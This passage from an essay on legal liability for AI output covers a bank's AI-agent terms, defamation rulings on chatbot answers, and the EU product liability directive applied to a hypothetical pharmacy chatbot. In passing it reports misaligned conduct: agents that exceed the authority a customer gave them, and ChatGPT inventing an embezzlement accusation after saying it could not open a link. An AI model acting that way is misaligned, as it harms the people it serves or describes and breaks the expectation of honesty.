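Some errors take more work to find. A chatbot may cite a real case but misstate what the court decided, so the lawyer has to read the decision. It may also leave out a case that ruins the argument. Checking the citations won't reveal the omission, so a careful lawyer would also do some research independently of the chatbot. The American Bar Association said in 2024 that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task.

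The developer may also have done something wrong, even though the lawyer had a duty to check the cases. A company that sold a legal research tool knowing that the tool invented cases could hardly defend itself by saying that its customers were supposed to catch them.

### The bank customer and the AI agent

AI agents are a harder case because they can act before anyone checks their work. On 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems because doing so would be "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, *You don't want rogue agents*, 2026). He also warned that customers who give an outside agent access to their accounts must take responsibility for that decision, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社 (*华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make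 customers responsible if an agent misunderstands their instructions, does something unintended or exceeds the authority they gave it.

Citi went further in November. It warns customers against using outside agents, and treats whatever an agent does with their login details as authorised by the customer, even if the agent acts against the customer's instructions or the details leak to someone else. Customers must monitor the agent themselves. Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have also adopted terms on agents, and Wells Fargo's were due to take effect on 24 November, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). A customer who dislikes one bank's terms may find much the same at the next, as with the carmakers in 1960.

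The assumptions behind "buyer beware" fit this customer better than they fit the son. Nobody has to give an agent their password, and the bank gave a specific warning about doing so. The bank also did not choose the agent or profit from selling it. If an agent moves 5,000 euros into a risky fund on the customer's instructions and the fund falls, the customer should bear the loss.

It is less clear who should pay if the customer asked the agent to move 500 euros and it moved 5,000. The customer could not have inspected the agent for this fault and could not realistically watch it constantly. But the fault lies with the agent's developer, and the bank's terms do not prevent the customer from claiming against that company. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI laboratories should not have immunity from liability, and that the best way to ensure safety was to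 make developers answer for their products, 财联社 reported.

If a thief steals the password from the agent's developer and empties the account, the bank may be able to prevent the loss at the lowest cost. It can compare the transfer with the customer's usual behaviour and hold it until the customer confirms. A rule that left all such losses with customers would give the bank less reason to make these checks.

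American law may not let banks go that far. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, banks bear most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer if the customer reports it promptly. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit, unless the customer "furnished" that person with the means of access, which can be a code as well as a card. But the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, say that a customer who was tricked into sharing account details has not furnished the means of access, and that transfers made with details obtained by fraud or robbery are unauthorised.

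A customer who gives a password to a fake agent set up by criminals seems to be protected, but one who gives it to a genuine agent that makes a mistake may not be. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) considers an agent that uses a customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets, and asks whether the customer authorised the purchase. He thinks banks may end up paying for some of these errors, but nobody yet knows how courts will decide. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting such losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

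Banks also have a financial reason to discourage agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that earn no interest. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays 3 per cent or more. Paying 3 per cent on all those deposits would cost the three banks 47 billion dollars a year, close to half their combined earnings. The security risks are real, but banks with this much at stake are not neutral judges of them.

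Some banks already offer safer arrangements than sharing a password. Citi lets some outside services read account information but not move money. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers trade through chatbots, but customers must approve each trade, and the chatbots cannot make payments or withdraw money. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer way to support agents, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Once a bank offers a safer option, a customer who hands over a password anyway will have a much weaker complaint.

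| | Customer asking about medicines | Lawyer citing cases | Bank customer using an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they check the output? | Only by asking an expert | Yes, in a legal database | Often only after the money has moved |
| Can they refuse it? | Yes, if a pharmacist is available | Yes | Yes, by not sharing the password |
| Who can avoid the loss most cheaply? | The pharmacy chain | The lawyer, for invented cases | The customer, the developer or the bank, depending on what went wrong |
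| Is it fair to leave the loss with them? | No, unless they ignored a specific warning | Yes | For their own bad instructions, but not for every theft or malfunction |

### The moral crumple zone

A company can also move the risk to an employee by putting them in charge of a system they cannot really control. The employee can then become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and its makers.

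The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a difficult example. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving, and had recently reduced the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The test driver, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

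The driver was partly to blame, since investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But people are bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene, and Uber could have planned for that. Punishing only the driver ignored the responsibility of the people who had decided how much would depend on one person's attention.

The pharmacy chain could create the same situation. Suppose it stopped selecting high-risk answers for review and told one pharmacist to approve all 200,000 answers a year. If she worked 1,700 hours, she would have about 31 seconds for each, but checking an answer against the interaction table takes a minute. Her name would be on every dangerous answer she missed. The chain could then tell a court that a qualified professional had reviewed the advice, although it had not given her enough time to review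 it properly.

A duty to verify is reasonable only if the person has enough time, knowledge and authority to catch the error and stop the harm. The check must also be independent of the system. Asking ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real did not verify them. Finally, the loss the check can be expected to prevent should outweigh the effort of checking, so it is reasonable to ask a customer to check a flagged answer but not every answer.

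Sellers who want users to verify everything should also consider how useful their product would still be. If an AI tool drafts a brief that would have taken a lawyer six hours to write, and the lawyer spends two hours checking it, the tool has still saved four hours. A pharmacy customer who must phone a pharmacist to check every answer from an AI tool saves nothing by using it.

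## What disclaimers are worth in court

The pharmacy chain would probably still point to the notice under its chatbot and the terms of use on its website. Both are disclaimers, meaning caveats or contract terms meant to reduce a provider's legal responsibility. A notice is evidence that the son had reason to doubt the answer. A contract term goes further, because it is meant to block his claim even if the chain was careless.

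The best-known court cases about false chatbot answers concern lost money and damaged reputations, not injuries, but the mother's lawyers could still learn from them.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

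Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

The airline's other defence was closer to a disclaimer. It argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more accurate than another. Air Canada also mentioned the terms of its contract with passengers but did not give the tribunal the relevant part, so the case does not show whether a clear term would have helped.

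Of the well-known cases, this one is closest to the pharmacy's, because a deployer misinformed its own customer, who believed the answer. The son was in a better position than Moffatt in one respect, because his answer included no link, while Moffatt had failed to follow the one he was given. Moffatt won because he had relied on a careless statement. The mother relied on her son instead, so she would probably have to bring an ordinary negligence claim for her injury.

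### A reader who did not believe the answer

Mark Walters, an American radio host known for defending gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation over a false statement that ChatGPT made to one journalist, Frederick Riehl. Riehl was researching a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* describes what happened. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after he asked several times it invented a summary in which Walters was a foundation official accused of embezzlement. Riehl already had a copy of the complaint, and within an hour and a half he knew the summary was false.

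In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds:

1. **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly about errors, ChatGPT had told him it could not read the document, and he knew from experience that it made things up.
2. **Fault.** Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be false, and he could not.
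3. **Damages.** Walters admitted that the statement had not harmed him. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Walters had argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make false statements. The court answered that liability on that basis would be strict liability, not negligence. The pharmacy chain could give the same answer to anyone who claimed that only a perfect chatbot is good enough, but it would not rebut a complaint that the chain had skipped a pharmacist's review worth more than it cost.

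The court also credited OpenAI with leading the industry in reducing errors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet it. Under Hand's reasoning in the tugboat case, that standard would not be conclusive, but Walters did not offer the court another one.

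If Riehl had believed the summary and published it, Walters might have lost listeners or sponsors, and the ruling on damages would no longer help OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue that anyone who had seen its warnings should have checked the summary, but the ruling on meaning would also be weaker because the court relied heavily on what Riehl himself knew. The media-law blog Inforrm predicts that this reasoning will become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more. Walters would still have had to prove fault, which is difficult for a public figure. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, and could bring the expert evidence that Walters lacked.

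*Walters* therefore offers little protection to a provider whose user believed the output. The son did believe the chatbot, and his mother was clearly harmed. *Walters* is also a single trial court's decision, which other courts need not follow, and Goldman considers the case too weak to draw many lessons from.

### Google's answers in Germany

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two related publishers (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, then began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it linked to, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

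Under German law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages is liable only after someone has notified it of a manifest infringement, as Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable because the overview was Google's own statement. The AI had summarised the results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and added claims that none of the linked pages made. The judges also saw that the publishers might otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had not made the claims and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

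Google argued that users could check the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if the reader could have disproved it with more research. It compared the overview's readers to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. The overview made sense by itself, and the judges found no sign in it that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check. They added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

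The court therefore did not decide how much a prominent warning would have helped Google. Such a warning would have given users a reason to check, but Google would still have had to overcome the court's view that the chance to check does not excuse a false statement.

The order is an interim injunction. Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach, but the publishers receive no damages. Google had already stopped showing the false text, and a newer overview told users not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The judges still saw a risk that the AI would generate the old claims again. Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Security Management reports that a spokesperson told Ars Technica the decision was "not yet final".

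Techdirt worries that some companies might leave any country that follows the Munich court, because none can guarantee correct answers. This is a serious concern for chatbots, whose entire service is answering questions. But the court suggested that a provider might have to check a statement only after someone complains about it. It did not need to settle the point, because the publishers had complained both by email and through Google's online form.

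Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case over a Google overview that had listed cheap imitations of a company's perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court did not treat this as Google's own use of the brand names, because every statement linked to a matching search result and a reasonable user would see the text as a search format. The pharmacy's chatbot is more like the overview in the Munich case, since it composes its own answers and offers them under the chain's name.

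In October, German lawyers reported a second ruling against Google, issued by the regional court in Aachen on 24 September (case 8 O 268/26). It concerned AI Mode, a part of Google's search engine that writes longer answers. A former head physician at a university hospital learned from a colleague how AI Mode answered a search for his name and the German word for suspension from work. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the answer described him as having harassed his secretary on a business trip and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. The AI had apparently confused him with another former employee of the hospital. The newspaper articles it linked to did not name him.

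The doctor complained to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, and a lawyer's letter did not help. The court banned the statements 27 days after his first complaint (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The court followed the Munich court's reasoning and also relied on Google's knowledge of the error.

The Aachen judges said Google would have found the mistake if it had checked the doctor's objections with its own AI. That may be true in his case, but asking an AI is generally a poor way to check a claim, since ChatGPT's replies to the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* described an invented case as real. An employee would have had better evidence from reading the linked articles.

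Pfitzer advises companies that run chatbots to set up a working process to check complaints and delete false statements. The pharmacy chain should do so too, but the mother needed more. A false statement about a person can stay online for weeks, so removing it after a complaint still prevents harm. With a dangerous answer, the first complaint may come only after someone is in the hospital.

### Starbuck v Google

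American law may still move closer to the German rulings. On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation case against Google (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck says that Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a well-known white supremacist.

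At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. Adams did not decide whether Google is liable, and she postponed the new questions about AI. *Walters* ended at a later stage, after both sides had been able to gather evidence.

Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says the chatbot generated statements to that effect. Adams called the theory sensational but would not dismiss it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The chatbot's statements should count for little, because models often misdescribe their own reasoning. Google's internal records would be far more useful, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

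### Why the results differ

| Case | Who complained | Warning | Did a reader believe the output? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The customer who asked | Only a link to the correct policy | Yes | The airline had to pay |
| *Walters* | A man the output described | Repeated, and the reader knew of them | No | The claim failed |
| Munich | Two publishers the output described | None in the overview, the court found | Not at issue | Injunction |
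| Aachen | A doctor the output described | None that changed the result | Not at issue | Injunction |
| *Starbuck* | A man the output described | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | The case continues |

Part of the difference comes from what the claimants wanted. Walters sued for damages and had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. The publishers and the doctor asked the courts to stop a false statement. German law does not require fault for that, so evidence of Google's care would have mattered little.

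A notice can inform the person who reads it, but the person the output describes has not agreed to anything and may never have used the product. Walters's reputation was protected in one conversation because Riehl did not believe ChatGPT's accusation. If ChatGPT had repeated it to a thousand people, some would probably have believed it despite the notice.

Like the doctor in Aachen, the mother never saw a warning. The notice could still matter to her claim, because her son's decision led to her harm and the chain would argue that he should have checked the answer. But checking every unmarked answer would burden customers more than it helped them, so a general notice does not make his decision unreasonable.

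### Terms of service

A contract term can bind the son only if he agreed to it. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an American appeals court refused to enforce terms that users would have seen only if they scrolled past the download button. The pharmacy chain's terms would be more likely to hold up if customers had to tick a box before their first question, although few would read the terms. The chain might also argue that a free chatbot creates no contract with the customer, but then its terms would not bind him either.

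Many technology companies offer their products "as is", meaning the customer accepts any faults. In American sales law, these words usually remove the implied warranties. They do not clearly excuse carelessness, so companies often add a limit on damages. If the chain's terms limited every claim to 100 euros, a customer with an average injury could recover 0.2 per cent of the loss.

American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, or grossly unfair. The leading case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965). A shop in Washington sold furniture on credit under a contract that let it take back everything a customer had bought over several years if she missed payments on the latest item. The appeals court described unconscionability as one side's lack of meaningful choice combined with terms that unreasonably favour the other, and sent the case back to the trial court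 to examine both.

A customer of the pharmacy chain could argue both, because nobody can negotiate with a website and a limit of 100 euros on a 50,000-euro injury is very one-sided. The chain would reply that the customer could have gone to the counter. For consumer goods, the Uniform Commercial Code presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury is unconscionable. A chatbot's answer may not count as goods, but a court could apply similar reasoning.

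Some American courts also reject such terms on public policy grounds. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence as a condition of admission. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid, partly because the hospital offered a service of great public importance and the patient had no real bargaining power. Advice about medicines is also important to the public, though a customer typing at home is under less pressure than a patient who needs hospital care.

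European law gives consumers firmer protection. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a term that the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair begins with those that limit a company's liability for a consumer's death or injury. German law forbids outright any standard terms that exclude a company's liability for injuries caused by its negligence. EU law also bans terms that exclude liability for injuries caused by defective products.

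The terms would not bind relatives like the mother, who suffer on average 2.5 of the four injuries a year. Even if courts fully enforced the terms against customers, the chain would still pay for those 2.5 injuries, so its yearly bill would fall from 200,000 to 125,000 euros.

That would still be enough to change the chain's behaviour. If the pharmacist catches three-quarters of the dangerous answers of both kinds, her review would now save the chain 93,750 euros a year and cost it 120,000. The chain would therefore have a financial reason to drop the review, even though it prevents 150,000 euros of harm. This is a better argument against enforcing such terms than saying that nobody reads them.

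Courts are less protective of businesses. The Uniform Commercial Code does not presume that a limit on commercial losses is unfair, so courts will often enforce a developer's "as is" clause against a large deployer. The chain could then have to compensate the mother in full and recover little or nothing from the developer.

### Headlines and small print

A disclaimer can also fail because it contradicts the company's own advertising. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), American companies posted cheques for about $3.50 to small businesses and individuals. Under the small print, anyone who cashed one signed up for an internet service with a monthly fee. About 225,000 recipients cashed the cheques, but fewer than 1 per cent ever used the service. The appeals court held that a mailing can deceive people through the overall impression it gives, even if it contains truthful disclosures.

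The EU Court of Justice took a similar view of a fruit tea in *Teekanne* (2015). The box showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, but the tea contained neither, nor any flavouring made from them. Although the list of ingredients was correct, the court held that such a list may not be enough to correct a false impression created by the rest of the packaging.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, has applied these ideas to AI. It acted against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

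Suppose the pharmacy chain advertised its chatbot as "a pharmacist's advice, day and night" and added in small print that answers might be wrong and were not medical advice. The disclaimer would contradict the promise that attracted the customer. A regulator could object without waiting for an injury, and the mother's lawyers could use the slogan to explain why her son had trusted the answer. "Look up your medicines here, then ask our pharmacist before you combine them" would be a less attractive slogan, but it would be consistent with the disclaimer.

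## How a defect is proved when nobody can see inside

Even if the chain's disclaimers fail, the mother would lose a negligence claim if the chain had taken every reasonable precaution. Strict liability removes that obstacle because the dispute is then about the product's safety, not the company's conduct.

### A lathe and a bottle

The leading American case is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool his wife had given him as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had complained too late to rely on its warranties. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that Greenman did not need a warranty, because a manufacturer that puts a product on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, is liable if a defect injures someone.

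Traynor had proposed this rule in 1944, after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. His colleagues let the jury infer that the bottler had been negligent, despite evidence that it tested its bottles carefully. Traynor thought it more honest to make the bottler pay without pretending to know it had been careless. Unlike the waitress, the bottler could insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers.

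Strict liability spares the mother from proving carelessness, but she still has to prove a defect. Like her, Greenman was hurt by something a relative had obtained. His experts could point to the screws that had failed to hold the machine steady, but nobody can identify the weight in a language model that made it approve the painkiller.

### The mother's claim under the new European law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes it easier to prove a defect. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Suppose the pharmacy chain launches its chatbot in January 2027 and the son asks his question that spring.

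His mother's lawyers would first check that the directive covers the chatbot. Article 4 lists software as a product, and according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), this applies whether the software runs on a customer's device or over the internet. It also doesn't matter that the chatbot is free, because the chain supplies it as part of its business. The directive covers her type of injury too.

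Under Article 8, she can claim against the chain as a manufacturer because it put its own name on the chatbot. The developer is also liable if its model, a component of the chatbot, was defective and made the chatbot defective. Either company may have to pay her the full 50,000 euros and then try to recover a share from the other. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the chain's design or instructions, such as the instruction to keep answers short.

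Next she needs evidence from the companies. If she can make her claim plausible, perhaps with a screenshot, her hospital records and a pharmacist's statement, Article 9 lets the court order them to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require them to present it in a form she can understand. If a company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A chain that never kept the conversation might avoid this presumption, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. But if the product lacked a legally required ability to keep logs, the recitals list that as a reason to presume a defect.

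Proving the defect is the hardest stage. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, given how the company presents the product, its foreseeable uses and its intended users.

The chain would ask the court to judge the chatbot as a whole. It would argue that if its own staff gave dangerous answers more often than the chatbot's one in 5,000, the chatbot would be safer than the service people already accept. The mother's lawyers would reply that nobody excuses an exploding bottle because the other 4,999 were safe. That comparison is imperfect, because an exploding bottle usually differs from the rest of its batch, while every customer uses the same chatbot. The chatbot's errors are more like the side effects of a medicine, which do not automatically make the medicine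 defective.

But patients accept side effects in return for a benefit, and nobody benefits from hearing that a dangerous combination is safe. The mother's lawyers could also cite the factor in Article 7 that covers products whose purpose is to prevent damage. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a tool that people consult to avoid harmful combinations has a similar purpose. The mother would probably have the better argument, especially if a simple check against the interaction table would have caught the error.

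The notice under the chatbot would not protect the chain from liability. Under the directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

### Presumptions that help the claimant

The mother must still prove her case, but Article 10 makes this easier with rebuttable presumptions, which are facts the court takes as true unless the other side disproves them. A court must presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The standard example is an exploding glass bottle. A fluent but wrong answer is a less obvious malfunction, although a pharmacist would recognise the error at once.

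Article 10(4) is more useful when nobody can explain the model. It applies if a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure in proving the defect or its link to the damage, particularly because of technical complexity. She then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning, and under them she does not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make her case harder to prove.

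To show that a defect is likely, her lawyers could ask the chatbot the son's question a few hundred times and count the dangerous answers. They could also use the chain's test results. The chain could try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the son typed the wrong medicine. If neither side had a record of the conversation, she would probably still lose.

She also has to show that the wrong answer caused her bleeding, since some people on blood thinners bleed without taking a painkiller. Suppose 2 in 1,000 patients like her would bleed seriously in a given week on the blood thinner alone, and 6 in 1,000 on both medicines. If *r* is the ratio of the higher risk to the lower, then

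chance that the painkiller caused the bleeding = (*r* − 1) ÷ *r* = (3 − 1) ÷ 3 = 67%

If the painkiller raised the risk only from 2 to 3 in 1,000, the chance that it caused her injury would be 33 per cent, and she could not show that it more likely than not did so. But once she has established a defect, the court must presume under Article 10(3) that the defect caused her injury if such a defect typically causes injuries of that kind. Internal bleeding is typical of this combination, so the chain would have to disprove the causal link, and it could use the same statistics to try.

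### The chain's defences

Under Article 11, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under the recitals, discoverability depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the company knew. The general fault was easy to find, even if, as the chain might argue, nobody could have predicted the particular answer the son received. At least 30 of the 4,000 high-risk answers a year are dangerous, so testing 375 high-risk answers would have had a 94 per cent chance of revealing a dangerous one.

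The defence is more plausible if a model fails only on very unusual wording that no known method would find. Even then, under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Member states may also limit or exclude the defence under certain conditions.

The chain might blame the son for not checking. Under Article 13 of the directive, his failure to check cannot reduce his mother's compensation, because he is a third party and she is not responsible for him. If he had taken the tablets himself after ignoring a specific warning, a court could have reduced his own compensation.

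The terms of use would not protect the chain either, because Article 15 prohibits contract terms that limit or exclude this liability. The 100-euro limit in the earlier example would have no effect, and national laws cannot cap the liability either. She would have three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible.

### What the directive leaves out

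Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property they use exclusively for work. It also does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Jake Moffatt recover his airfare, nor would it help a bank customer whose AI agent moved too much money. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. People with these losses may still have claims under other laws, but they often have to prove fault.

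The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes such a program is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the program into its own product is liable for the program's defects.

### Software or information

The chain's best argument may be that a wrong answer is information rather than a software defect. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

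The argument draws on an Austrian case in which a newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice concerned horseradish and was not part of the newspaper's own characteristics. The court treated the advice as a service and did not rule out claims based on fault. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary on the case, agrees with the result but not with all of the court's arguments.

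The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product subject to strict liability, which it feared would discourage people from sharing ideas. It also saw no clear line between a book on exercising properly and one on living a good life. The publisher had neither written nor edited the book, and the court held that it had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

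The chain could argue that its chatbot, like the newspaper and the book, gave bad advice about something else. If the chain had published its interaction table as an e-book with one wrong entry, the directive would probably not apply. It would be odd for the same wrong sentence to create strict liability just because a computer produced it.

But a program for checking medicines that approves a dangerous pair has failed at its main task, while a newspaper with a mistake in its health column still works as a newspaper. The judges in *Winter* distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which American courts had treated as products. They compared a chart to a compass, which also only gives information, but whose maker can be liable if it leads someone over a cliff. They suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

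The directive offers some support for this view. A continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system can count as a component of that system, so the rules can cover some information. The chatbot's interaction table could be a component in the same way. The recitals also describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which is how the chatbot produced its answer.

A court should treat the pharmacy chatbot's answer as the result of defective software, since the chain built the chatbot to do this particular job. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot that correctly summarises a mistaken essay about diets, because the mistake came from the essay. No court has yet applied the new directive to either case, and the uncertainty could discourage lawyers from taking small claims.

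### When an update makes a new product

If the chain had launched its chatbot in November 2026, the old directive would normally still apply. Its definition of a product, cited in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021), covers movable goods and electricity but does not mention software. The mother's claim would be much weaker unless a later update had made the chatbot a new product.

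If an update is a "substantial modification", the product counts as new from the date of the change, and the ten-year period after which claims normally expire starts again. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they set no threshold, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk.

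This can be uncertain, as in the earlier example of an update that shifts errors towards relatives. The total stays at 40 dangerous answers a year, but those about relatives rise from 25 to 34. The chain would argue that the risk has not increased, and the mother's lawyers would argue that it has risen by 36 per cent for people like her. Replacing the whole model would be more likely to count. Even then, a developer that had written "we will replace the model regularly" in its first risk assessment could claim to have foreseen the change. Courts should not accept such vague wording, because every developer would then use it.

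Smaller updates can still make a company liable under the new rules. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if it came from software under their control, including updates.

### American tests for a defect

American courts mostly use two tests for a defective design, and the choice varies by state. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The mother could argue that people expect a pharmacy to know which medicines are dangerous together. The chain could reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, especially with a notice below the answer. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. The mother may therefore be unable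 to use it if the court thinks the case is about language models rather than pharmacies.

The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which makes the test similar to the Hand formula. The obvious alternative here is to check every answer against the interaction table. If that cost 40,000 euros a year and stopped 30 dangerous answers, it would prevent 150,000 euros of losses. An expert could build a chatbot with this check and ask it the same questions as the original. The test suits opaque systems because she would not need to understand the model's weights.

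If a claim for a defective product fails, a court can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. Courts also usually require that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm.

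Dangerous answers are different from falling barrels because they happen even at careful companies. A chain that pays for a pharmacist's review still injures one person a year, while one that skips it injures four. How strongly an injury suggests carelessness therefore depends on how many chains skip the review. If all the chains are the same size, the chances are:

| Share of chains that skip the review | Chance that an injury came from one of them |
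|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 31% |

When nine chains in ten are careful, the injury alone is poor evidence of negligence. The mother's lawyers would do better to find out whether this chain had carried out the review.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American case on whether a chatbot is a product began after Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users converse with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

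In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let much of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* continue. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish what had caused the boy's death. The company argued that the U.S. Constitution protected its chatbots' output as speech, but the judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The free-speech organisation FIRE calls this analysis "cursory" on its page about the case.

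The company also argued that the app was a service. The judge held that it was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from its ideas or expressions. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that these design choices had made the harmful conversations possible.

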